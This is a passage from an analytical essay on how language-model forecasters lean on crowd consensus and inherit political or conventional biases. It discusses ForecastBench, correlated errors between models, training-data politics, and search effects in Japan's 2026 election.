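| The due-date price, unchanged | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's leading system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The institute runs its baseline models, which are ordinary language models without search, on the same questions with and without the price. Seeing the price improved their score in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points. Without it, they scored barely better than if they had answered 50% to every question.

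Yet the same models would have done better by repeating the market price. Their changes to it raised the Brier score by about 0.017. If those changes were unrelated to the market's errors, they would have to be about 13 percentage points in size, since 0.13² is about 0.017. This estimate is rough, because the models' scores are medians over many runs and the reference score comes from the whole pool of questions.

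Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given, but the test compared them with the newer, due-date price. An entry that exactly copied the price it was given would fall short of the newer price by 0.0076 on average and, with enough questions, could be among the 442. The 527 may also include runs that were never given a price. The published leaderboard offers a better comparison: 204 of its 273 entries (75%) scored no higher than 70.93.

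Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market convincingly. Their individual p-values were 0.004 and 0.017, but neither is significant after correcting for 527 tests. That correction is arguably too strict, because other people had singled out these two before Dominus did the analysis. The superforecasters' small sample of 57 questions is a better reason for caution.

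Even a clear win over the older price would not prove that a system has better judgment. Some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as the ones about commodity prices that Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* mentions. On these, a system that looks up the latest figure has ten days of information that the older price lacks, so it could win without detecting any mistake by the market.

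The superforecasters could also see the market price. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their result, too, therefore measures what they added to the crowd forecast, not how well they would forecast without it.

### Starting from the analysts' consensus

Financial analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings per share, and their average is a crowd forecast too. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 language models companies' quarterly reports and asked for the next quarter's earnings. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. They received the analysts' average under both of the study's conditions. In one, they gave a forecast of their own. In the other, they gave only an adjustment, which the researchers added to the average:

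forecast = analysts' average + adjustment.

Starting from the analysts' average forecast made the models agree more with the analysts. The share of model forecasts that fell between the analysts' lowest and highest rose from 41.1% to 59.5%. But the models' mean absolute error against the earnings companies later reported also rose, by 10.8 in units of earnings per share.

The effect on most companies must have been much smaller than that increase. The instructions let the models adjust the analysts' average by at most 3 in either direction. If the models obeyed, a forecast could miss the reported figure by much more than 3 only when the average was already far off. A few extreme averages, perhaps from errors in the data, probably caused most of the increase. The models beat the median analyst about as often under both conditions, though they beat the best analyst less often when they had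 to start from the average.

The extreme cases still show a drawback of depending on the crowd. A model that can only adjust the crowd average by 3 can't disregard an absurd average the way a model that gives its own forecast can.

However, the models weren't reliably better than analysts when they made their own forecasts. Even the strongest beat the median analyst only about 40–43% of the time. On average, the models' forecasts ranked at the 43rd percentile of the analysts', but 35% were below every analyst's forecast and 24% were above every analyst's. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed these departures, because the high and low ones largely cancelled out.

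### Following too closely and departing without reason

A model can give the crowd too much weight or too little, and both make its forecasts less accurate. Compared with the best weight, w*, a weight of w adds

(w − w*)² × G

to the Brier score, where G is the mean squared gap between the model's own forecasts and the crowd's. The figures from Alur and colleagues for heavily traded markets imply a G of about 0.045, or a typical gap of 21 points. With w* at 0.67, copying the market outright adds 0.33² × 0.045, or about 0.005. Ignoring the market adds 0.67² × 0.045, or about 0.020. For that system, stubbornness would cost four times as much as copying.

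On ForecastBench, too, unjustified departures from the market price seem to be the more common fault. Most entries would have scored better by submitting that price unchanged, so their developers could move up the leaderboard by making their systems copy more. These departures did the most harm when the price was near 0% or 100%. Relative to the market, the average entry's Brier score was 0.035 worse on those questions than on questions with prices near 50%. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013.

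A model can have both faults, for example by copying prices on elections and wrongly moving far from them on wars. A single average weight would hide this, so the auditor should check each subject separately.

To find out which fault a model has, the auditor can test whether its departures from the price go far enough. With o as the outcome, c as the price the model received and f as its final forecast, the auditor fits the line

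o − c = a + b × (f − c) + noise.

The intercept, a, accounts for any general tendency of the market to be too high or too low. If b is 1, the model's departures from the market are the right size on average. If b is above 1, the model moves in the right direction but not far enough, which is consensus bias. If b is between 0 and 1, the model moves too far, and if b is 0, its departures carry no information.

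Suppose a model forecasts 65% on many questions that the market prices at 60%, and the market is otherwise unbiased. If 75% of these events happen, b is 0.15/0.05, or 3, and the model should have moved three times as far from the price. If 61% happen, b is 0.2, and the model moved five times as far as it should have. Its forecasts are equally close to the price in both cases, so no measure of closeness could distinguish them.

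The more closely a model copies the market, the more questions the test needs. If the model's departures from the market price have a standard deviation of 5 points and the market's Brier score is 0.085, distinguishing a b of 2 from a b of 1 takes about 265 independent questions, by the same power calculation as for partisan tilt. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, it takes about 6,600. If a model copies exactly, f − c is always zero and b cannot be calculated, so the auditor has to run the model without the price and check whether its own forecasts would get any weight when combined with the market's.

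## Shared errors and conventional wisdom when no crowd forecast is shown

A model that is not shown a market price can still repeat the prevailing view, because it may have learned that view from its training text. With no crowd forecast in the prompt to compare against, researchers look for indirect signs, such as models making the same mistakes as each other or as people. These shared errors are common, but they are weak evidence because independent forecasters also tend to be wrong about the same events.

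A model may also have learned an actual crowd forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Traders had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model could have picked up their forecast in training or through search.

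### Three models on 568 questions

The most direct attempt to measure shared errors is Spiro's May 2026 paper. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of each of 568 Metaculus questions and asked for a single probability without an explanation. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions as likely leaks because all three models were right with more than 95% confidence.

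| Forecaster | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.084 | 0.100 |

The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs of models at 0.75 and 0.74. The average correlation was 0.77, or 0.78 without the flagged questions. Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single model.

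All three were much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, so they were not simply repeating its forecasts. Any conventional view they shared was cruder than the crowd's, perhaps the impression a reader would get from press coverage.

### Independent opinions with correlated errors

Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to decide whether to answer 0.6 or 0.4. Their errors will be correlated even though their forecasts are independent.

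| A's forecast | B's forecast | Errors of A and B if the event happens | Errors of A and B if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 and −0.4 | +0.6 and +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 and −0.6 | +0.6 and +0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 and −0.4 | +0.4 and +0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 and −0.6 | +0.4 and +0.4 |

Both errors are negative whenever the event happens and positive whenever it doesn't. Their correlation is 0.96, although the two opinions are completely independent.

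More generally, if forecasters' own mistakes are independent, their errors correlate at roughly

S / V,

where S is the Brier score of the best possible forecast and V is the variance of each forecaster's errors. In the example, S is 0.25 and V is 0.26. For Spiro's models, V averages about 0.162. If the best possible forecast would have scored 0.084, like the Metaculus crowd, independent mistakes would produce a correlation of 0.52. The crowd could follow the news, though, and the models had only the question and what they had learned in training. If the best forecast from that information would have scored 0.12, independent mistakes would produce a correlation of 0.74. The observed 0.77 is well above the first figure and barely above the second, so it is unclear how much of it comes from shared mistakes.

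Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which comes from an earlier study of different questions. Two people's probability forecasts would rarely have errors so weakly related. For a correlation of 0.2, the variance from their individual mistakes would have to be four times the variance from the unpredictability of the events. A fair comparison would set pairs of people against pairs of models of similar accuracy, using individual forecasts on the same questions, made on the same date with the same information.

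Another option is to estimate how hard each question was and count only the correlation that difficulty doesn't explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used quiz results to find substantial correlations among more than 300 models, with the highest among the larger and more accurate ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) took quiz results from the same sources and adjusted for difficulty. The correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

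Correcting for question difficulty can also hide real dependence between models. If every model in the analysis has the same blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, and it returned as they added other companies' models. An auditor should therefore estimate difficulty partly from human forecasts.

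Correlations between models and people have the same weakness. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports that the errors of GPT-5 models on ForecastBench correlated at 0.96 with human errors, the same figure as for the coin-tossers. The data also look faulty. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what answering 50% to every question would give. Asking the model for contrarian reasoning cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216, which would make sense if many outcomes were coded backwards. The correlation was only 0.22 in a second test, which used the results of survey experiments.

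Questions with fixed answers avoid the problem of chance outcomes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities with known values. All the models guessed too close to a middle value of around a million, so they overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for this tendency, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60–0.69. This is better evidence of shared mistakes than Spiro's, although the models were small and were not forecasting. Fortuna and Bertalanič warn that the correlation doesn't identify a cause, since similar training text, question wording and mistakes in the answer key could all produce it.

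### What correlation does to an average

Averaging N forecasters whose errors correlate at ρ gives the same error variance as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If each forecaster's errors have variance σ², the average of the N correlated forecasters has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N, while the average of n independent forecasters has an error variance of σ²/n.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Unlimited forecasters |
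|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Spiro's three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 1.3, which is the value for an unlimited number of such models. Spiro's figures imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would give a Brier score of about 0.150, slightly better than Claude's 0.161 but far worse than the crowd's 0.084. Averaging would also leave their shared bias toward yes in place.

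The formula correctly gives the benefit of averaging, whatever causes the correlation, but it doesn't show whether the forecasters think alike. For example, three of the coin-tossers would count as only 1.03 independent forecasters, because nearly all their error comes from events that nobody could predict.

### Larger crowds of models

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models could not search. Their combined forecasts did poorly on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

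| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on earlier questions | 0.264 |
| Answering 50% to everything | 0.250 |
| Formula using only two models | 0.243 |
| Logistic regression trained on earlier questions | 0.241 |

The simple average did worse than answering 50% on every question, so the models must have made many confident mistakes in the same direction, which averaging did not cancel. The trained methods did better. In the logistic regression, models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, while a model's accuracy made little difference. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

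Douven takes this as evidence that a crowd of models gains from diversity, as a human crowd does. But much of the improvement may have come from moving forecasts toward 50%. The two-model formula applies a logistic function to the difference between two models' probabilities, so it can only return values between 27% and 73%. It scored almost as well as the regression, and neither scored much better than forecasting 50% every time. The trained methods did gain some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, ranking an event that happened above one that didn't 63–66% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple average.

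Douven also compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended. The price scored 0.204 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.338. As with Spiro's models, the gap suggests that the model had not learned the crowd's forecast, or at least not accurately.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 FutureEval contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26. The larger team may have done worse because it included many weak bots. Discussion between models may not help either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of models debate their estimates for three rounds, disagreement within teams fell by 93% but their shared errors hardly changed, so the convergence was not a good reason to trust the models more.

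### Unanimous trading signals

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day, all three calls were Buy about 96–97% of the time. Zhang counted a call as correct if the stock moved in the predicted direction over about the next month. The models' errors correlated at 0.96, and the majority call was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three independent models of the same accuracy.

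The correlation between the models' errors adds little to the finding that they agreed, because when all three rate a stock Buy, they are necessarily right or wrong together, whether or not the advice is sensible. Their unanimous Buy ratings were right 7–9 percentage points more often than these stocks rose in general, so the ratings had some predictive value.

The figures also overstate agreement between the models because the sample excludes partial disagreements, where some models made a call and others did not. Zhang doesn't count Hold as a call, and all three models made a call on only 189 occasions. DeepSeek issued 205 Sell calls over the whole period, so most of them must have come when at least one other model made no call.

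Zhang did not compare the models with professional analysts, so the study doesn't show whether the models were following the prevailing view of each stock. The only human in the data was Zhang, who was even more bullish than the models and made three Sell calls out of 833.

### Human forecasts after ChatGPT

If forecasters consult models, shared errors could also spread from models to people. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each question, Spiro took the last crowd forecast before that month and the first one after 1 February 2023, then fitted

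change in crowd forecast = a + b₁ × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + b₂ × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast).

The second term accounts for people learning more about what would happen. Without it, the crowd seemed to move toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. When the term was included, b₂ was 0.023, meaning the crowd closed about 2% of its gap with the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are compatible with no influence or a modest one.

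The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Spiro suggests about 500 questions would be enough, but the paper's detection limit implies that an 80% chance would require about 1,300. Another limitation is that Spiro collected the model forecasts in 2025, from models that did not exist in early 2023, so no forecaster could have consulted them at the time.

### Five categories and the inheritance claim

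Spiro's inheritance claim, described earlier, rests on the average signed errors in five subjects.

| Subject | Questions, before and after ChatGPT | Models' error | Crowd's error before | Crowd's error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 and 11 | +0.079 | +0.001 | +0.017 |
| Geopolitics | 90 and 19 | +0.074 | +0.068 | −0.065 |
| Health | 34 and 6 | +0.121 | −0.016 | +0.168 |
| Society | 31 and 15 | +0.167 | +0.133 | +0.027 |
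| Technology | 16 and 8 | +0.249 | +0.250 | −0.081 |

The correlation of 0.87 between the models' errors and the crowd's earlier errors is based on only five points, and its 95% confidence interval is about −0.04 to 0.99 (p = 0.053). Much of the correlation comes from technology, where the crowd's earlier figure is an average of only 16 questions. Without technology, the correlation falls to 0.55 (p = 0.45).

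The correlation between the models' errors and the crowd's fell from 0.87 in the earlier period to −0.28 in the later one. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' biases, but the change was not significant (p = 0.92). The method could also help explain the drop, because both correlations use the same column of model errors. If that column covers both periods, about three quarters of its questions resolved before ChatGPT. The models' errors would then share most of their outcomes with the crowd's earlier errors and few with its later ones, which would raise the earlier correlation relative to the later one even if the models had inherited nothing from the crowd.

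### Testing models where the consensus is wrong

A model that follows an accurate consensus looks the same as one that reasons well. A decisive test would use questions on which the consensus is wrong and compare the model with human forecasts made at the same time.

Looking back for surprises is a misleading way to find such questions, though it is the obvious one. Suppose the crowd gives each of 100 events an 80% chance, and 80 of them happen. The crowd is perfectly calibrated, but an auditor who looks only at surprises would count 20 failures.

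| Forecast for every event | Brier score on the 20 surprises | Brier score on all 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.52 |

If models were judged only on questions the crowd got wrong, one that independently arrived at the correct 80% would seem to have copied the crowd's mistakes, while one that always contradicted the crowd would look very accurate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same problem for extreme events, where even skilful forecasters are bound to look bad if people judge them only after a disaster. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate the chance of extreme events. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that some comparisons of weather models still score only the forecasts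 made when an extreme event occurred, which favours models that predict too many extremes.

To avoid selecting questions by their outcomes, an auditor can choose a subject instead of individual questions. If past results show that the crowd's forecasts on a subject are consistently too high or too low, the auditor collects new questions on it, records human and model forecasts on the same day, and scores every question, including those the crowd gets right. The questions should be newer than the model's training data, and the model should have no access to published forecasts.

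The test also needs subjects on which the crowd errs in opposite directions. The figures below are invented average signed errors.

| Subject | Crowd | Model that follows the consensus | Model that always forecasts too low | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd usually too low | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Crowd usually too high | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |

The first row alone can't show whether a model follows the consensus or always forecasts too low. Even a match in both rows could occur because the model and the crowd independently misread the same evidence. A simple statistical forecast made from the same data would show whether a better answer was available.

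### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a good subject for this test because people had already underestimated it. A September 2025 study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

Later forecasts were too low as well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. The first two forecasts below are Todd's own, and they were higher than most people's.

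| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

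In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

Models seem to have made a similar mistake. Alexander reports that earlier in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The AI systems may have absorbed the prevailing view, found published human forecasts, or reached the same figure by looking at the same history of slow progress. We can't tell which from a single question. Some experts who spoke to Alexander also doubt that AI progress is a special problem for forecasters.

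Human forecasters' record is also less one-sided than the table suggests. Todd chose the comparisons after AI had advanced quickly, and all four outcomes depend partly on that acceleration, so the four mistakes are not independent. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, with events moving at about 70–90% of its pace. A safer test would use a survey whose questions were fixed in advance, such as the 2025 AI Digest survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

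Some of the model forecasts needed for the test already exist. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked several models to predict AI benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All expected further gains, but they disagreed widely about the size, especially for AI using tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, so they were not all repeating one conventional figure. Testing whether each model was too close to the human consensus would require human forecasts from the same date.

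Yes bias is unlikely to explain low forecasts of AI progress, because it would raise the forecast probability of a breakthrough. Outdated information is a more plausible explanation. A model whose training ended a year ago may start from old benchmark scores and forecast too little progress, even if it ignores what people expect. The auditor can check this by giving the model the latest scores.

The auditor should also extend the recent trend with a simple formula. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because they fell between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and partly because Todd assumed progress of a fixed number of percentage points a year. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a formula that allows for this is repeatedly more accurate than the human median, and a model with the same data stays close to the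 median, the model probably gives too much weight to the conventional view.

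## Tracing a bias to the training text

Spiro's comparison of model and crowd errors could not show where the errors came from, because that requires an experiment that changes the text. Text can influence a forecast in four ways, and each needs its own comparison.

| Route | Comparison that isolates it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First training text (pretraining) | Copies of one model trained on different text | Two bodies of text rarely differ only in their politics |
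| Post-training | The same model before and after post-training | Before post-training, models often ignore instructions |
| Documents found by search | The same model with search on and off | Turning search off also removes useful information |
| Wording of the prompt | The same question in different words | Some changes of wording add real information |

If a model has a partisan tilt of +0.05 with search and +0.02 without it, search accounts for 0.03. If the remaining 0.02 was already present before post-training, and stays the same however the auditor words the questions, pretraining text is its most likely source. Real effects may not add up so neatly, because post-training can change what a model searches for and how much weight it gives the results.

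### The political content of training data

Most AI companies keep their training data secret, so for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three models with public data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took large random samples of English documents and had two other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

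| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, post-training on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

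Language models assigned the labels, so the labels could be slanted. But a separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, showed an imbalance in the same direction in the pretraining data of OLMo 3 and Falcon 2. In tests, the labelling models also missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the opinions that the models express. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they scored the documents as

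stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents).

The models were scored on the same issues by whether they agreed with 239 policy statements. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pretraining datasets are so similar. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average. Before post-training, OLMo 3's stances correlate at 0.92 with those of its main pretraining data, so they must correlate at 0.77 or more with those of any dataset that correlates with that data at 0.96, even one OLMo 3 never trained on. A high correlation is therefore not enough to establish that a particular dataset shaped a particular model. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause.

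The study also concerns opinions, not forecasts. Many of the left-leaning documents were about subjects such as affordable housing and gender equality, and an article in favour of rent control may contain no predictions. To study bias in forecasts, it would be more useful to count the predictions in the training data and check how often each side wrongly predicted its own success.

The imbalance may look different in other languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million articles from state-controlled media and estimates how much web text comes from such outlets. In Uyghur, the figure is as high as 17.8%. A model trained on web text could learn different governments' expectations in different languages.

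### Further training on partisan news

Two groups of researchers changed the training text in 2023 and measured the effect. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues took two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained a separate copy of each on each of six text collections of similar size. Three collections came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets, and three came from Reddit forums grouped the same way. All copies of a model had the same starting point and training settings, so any systematic difference between them came from the text.

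Feng and colleagues measured the models' opinions with the political compass, a questionnaire that gives separate economic and social scores from −10 to +10. Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning, but most changes were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by 0.64 points on average after training on news and by 1.60 after training on Reddit. The largest reported change came from training on left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved that score from 2.97 to −3.03. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes.

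The training text also affected judgments that have right answers. Feng and colleagues trained the copies of RoBERTa to detect false political claims. Copies trained on left-leaning text were better at catching false claims from right-leaning media and worse at catching those from left-leaning media. Copies trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. This task is closer to forecasting than a questionnaire is, but it required no prediction because fact-checkers had already ruled on every claim.

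These models are tiny by current standards, and RoBERTa only fills in missing words. Later researchers have mostly used post-training to change the politics of larger models. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites an experiment by Weeber and colleagues in which post-training in English also changed models' political leanings in four other languages.

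The other 2023 study came closer to measuring expectations. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, trained copies of BERT, another model that fills in missing words, on news from particular outlets. They then gave each copy a survey statement with a blank, such as "business conditions are ___ than they were a year ago", and calculated

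score = probability of the word after news training / probability of the word before it.

If the probability of "worse" rises from 0.10 to 0.15, its score is 1.5. On questions about COVID-19, the answers' scores correlated at 0.458 with the share of each outlet's audience who gave each answer. For example, the copy trained on Fox News predicted that more people would call the virus a minor threat than the copy trained on CNN did.

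Chu and colleagues repeated the test with the University of Michigan's consumer survey. They trained models on a month of economic news and compared the models' answers with survey answers from the following month. The correlation was only 0.104 across all questions, but it was 0.264 for questions about the country's future and 0.129 for questions about people's own future. The higher correlation for national questions fits the finding that politics affects expectations about the nation more than expectations about people's own lives.

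The models were predicting what an audience would say, not what would happen. A model could accurately predict that Fox viewers expect a boom while giving one a low probability itself. The survey data cover only 2019 and 2020, when Donald Trump was president, so they cannot show whether each outlet's optimism reversed under a Democrat. Chu and colleagues add that their results do not prove that the news caused the audience's opinions.

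### Models trained only on text up to a set date

Some researchers control the dates of the training text instead of its politics, mainly to prevent leakage. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such model families. TiMaGPT, for instance, consists of twelve small models with cutoff years between 2011 and 2022.

In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of models with training-data cutoffs in each year from 1999 to 2024. They also filtered the post-training examples, keeping only conversations that someone could have had before 2000. To check for leakage, they gave each model a list of three successive presidents and asked for the next. No model correctly named a president who took office after its cutoff.

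The wrong answers are another example of old information that could be mistaken for partisanship. The models probably just repeated the most recent winner in their training text. Those with cutoffs in 2021, 2022 and 2023 all named Joe Biden as the winner in 2024, which looks like a Democratic tilt, but those with cutoffs from 2003 to 2007 all named George W. Bush as the winner in 2008, when he could not legally run again.

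The models' failure to name later presidents is also only modest evidence against leakage, because they missed 16 of the 83 presidents they should have known. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) points out that such a test works only if the model can recall events from before its cutoff.

He and colleagues used their ChronoGPT-Instruct models to predict the next day's stock returns from news and traded on the predictions. The best comparison model had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 1.76. ChronoGPT-Instruct's was 0.95, or 54% of that, so at least that share of the success did not depend on leakage. The rest could come from leakage or from greater ability, since one of the comparison models was pretrained on about 31 times as much text. An earlier paper on the same model family, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), found that leakage had a modest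 effect on such forecasts. Neither paper tested for partisan tilt.

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) explains that comparisons between old-text models and ordinary ones are hard to interpret because the old-text models are usually smaller and have less training. A difference in forecasts may therefore have nothing to do with the cutoff. The paper also tested estimates of US economic growth made at 150 dates between 2012 and 2024. Neither the models' memory of later events nor the documents they received improved the estimates measurably, though a test covering only 50 quarters could easily miss a small effect.

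The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares it with a "modern twin" that has the same design and used the same amount of training computation but learned from recent web text. The two models differ only in their training text, but that text differs in many ways, including its subjects and the errors from scanning old books.

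Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They present this as an early test of forecasting, but unfamiliar words could raise the score as much as unexpected events do.

Models trained on old text could be useful for studying consensus bias, because historians can document what people expected at the time. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, one such model, predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Those answers might repeat the common view of 1930, or they might extend the world described in talkie's training text into the future. Levine and colleagues found that talkie has some information about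 the Second World War, so its training text isn't perfectly clean, and its prediction about the war may depend on how the user asks.

### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training shows what post-training changed. For political opinions, post-training seems to strengthen an existing lean. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, OLMo 3 took the same side on most issues at every stage of training, but its stances were weaker before post-training. Part of that weakness may come from the test, because a model without post-training often fails to answer the question.

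Lerner and Yvon avoided this problem by not asking questions. They measured how unexpected a model finds a text, using

surprise in bits = −log₂ P(text),

where P(text) is the probability the model assigns to that exact sequence of words. They applied this to speeches and manifestos in 37 languages, with five models before and after post-training. The models generally found far-left, far-right and nationalist texts more surprising than social democratic ones.

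Post-training hardly changed the pattern. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 70B gave a higher probability to speeches by Portugal's Socialists (521 bits of surprisal) than to speeches of similar length by the far-right party Chega (592 bits). Afterwards the figures were 547 and 619, so the gap went from 71 bits to 72. In a separate test on speeches from the European Parliament, the parties' scores before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.99. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the differences come from pretraining.

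That conclusion is about a model's familiarity with each party's language. A model could assign a low probability to the wording of a nationalist speech because its training text contained few such speeches, yet still forecast the nationalists' share of the vote accurately. Post-training could also change the probabilities a model gives for events while hardly changing those it assigns to the wording of a speech.

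Cho and Koshiyama's comparison, described earlier, is more relevant to forecasting because it used probabilities. It found that the effect of post-training differed between companies, so results from OLMo 3 alone can't settle the question. However, it measured optimism, not partisan tilt.

### Search results in Japan's 2026 election

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) shows how web search can add to a model's political lean. In the week before Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 prompts to five models with web search. Each prompt described an invented voter and asked the model to recommend one of eleven parties. Most prompts also gave the voter's view on one of 12 issues, such as defence spending or nuclear power.

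When the voter held a left-leaning view, the models often recommended the Japanese Communist Party. Opposing a constitutional amendment, for example, raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though other left-wing parties held the same position. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the concentration on one party to the sources available. The Communist Party's website and newspaper, *Akahata*, are free for AI systems to use, while major Japanese news outlets block them. The party's website was among the most cited sources, and the models often classified *Akahata* as news media rather than as party publicity.

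The comparison with search turned off only partly supports this explanation, though Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* presents it as settled. Miyazaki and Hall retested four of the models in March.

| Model | Lean toward the Communist Party with search off |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | About as strong or slightly stronger |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | About as strong or slightly stronger |
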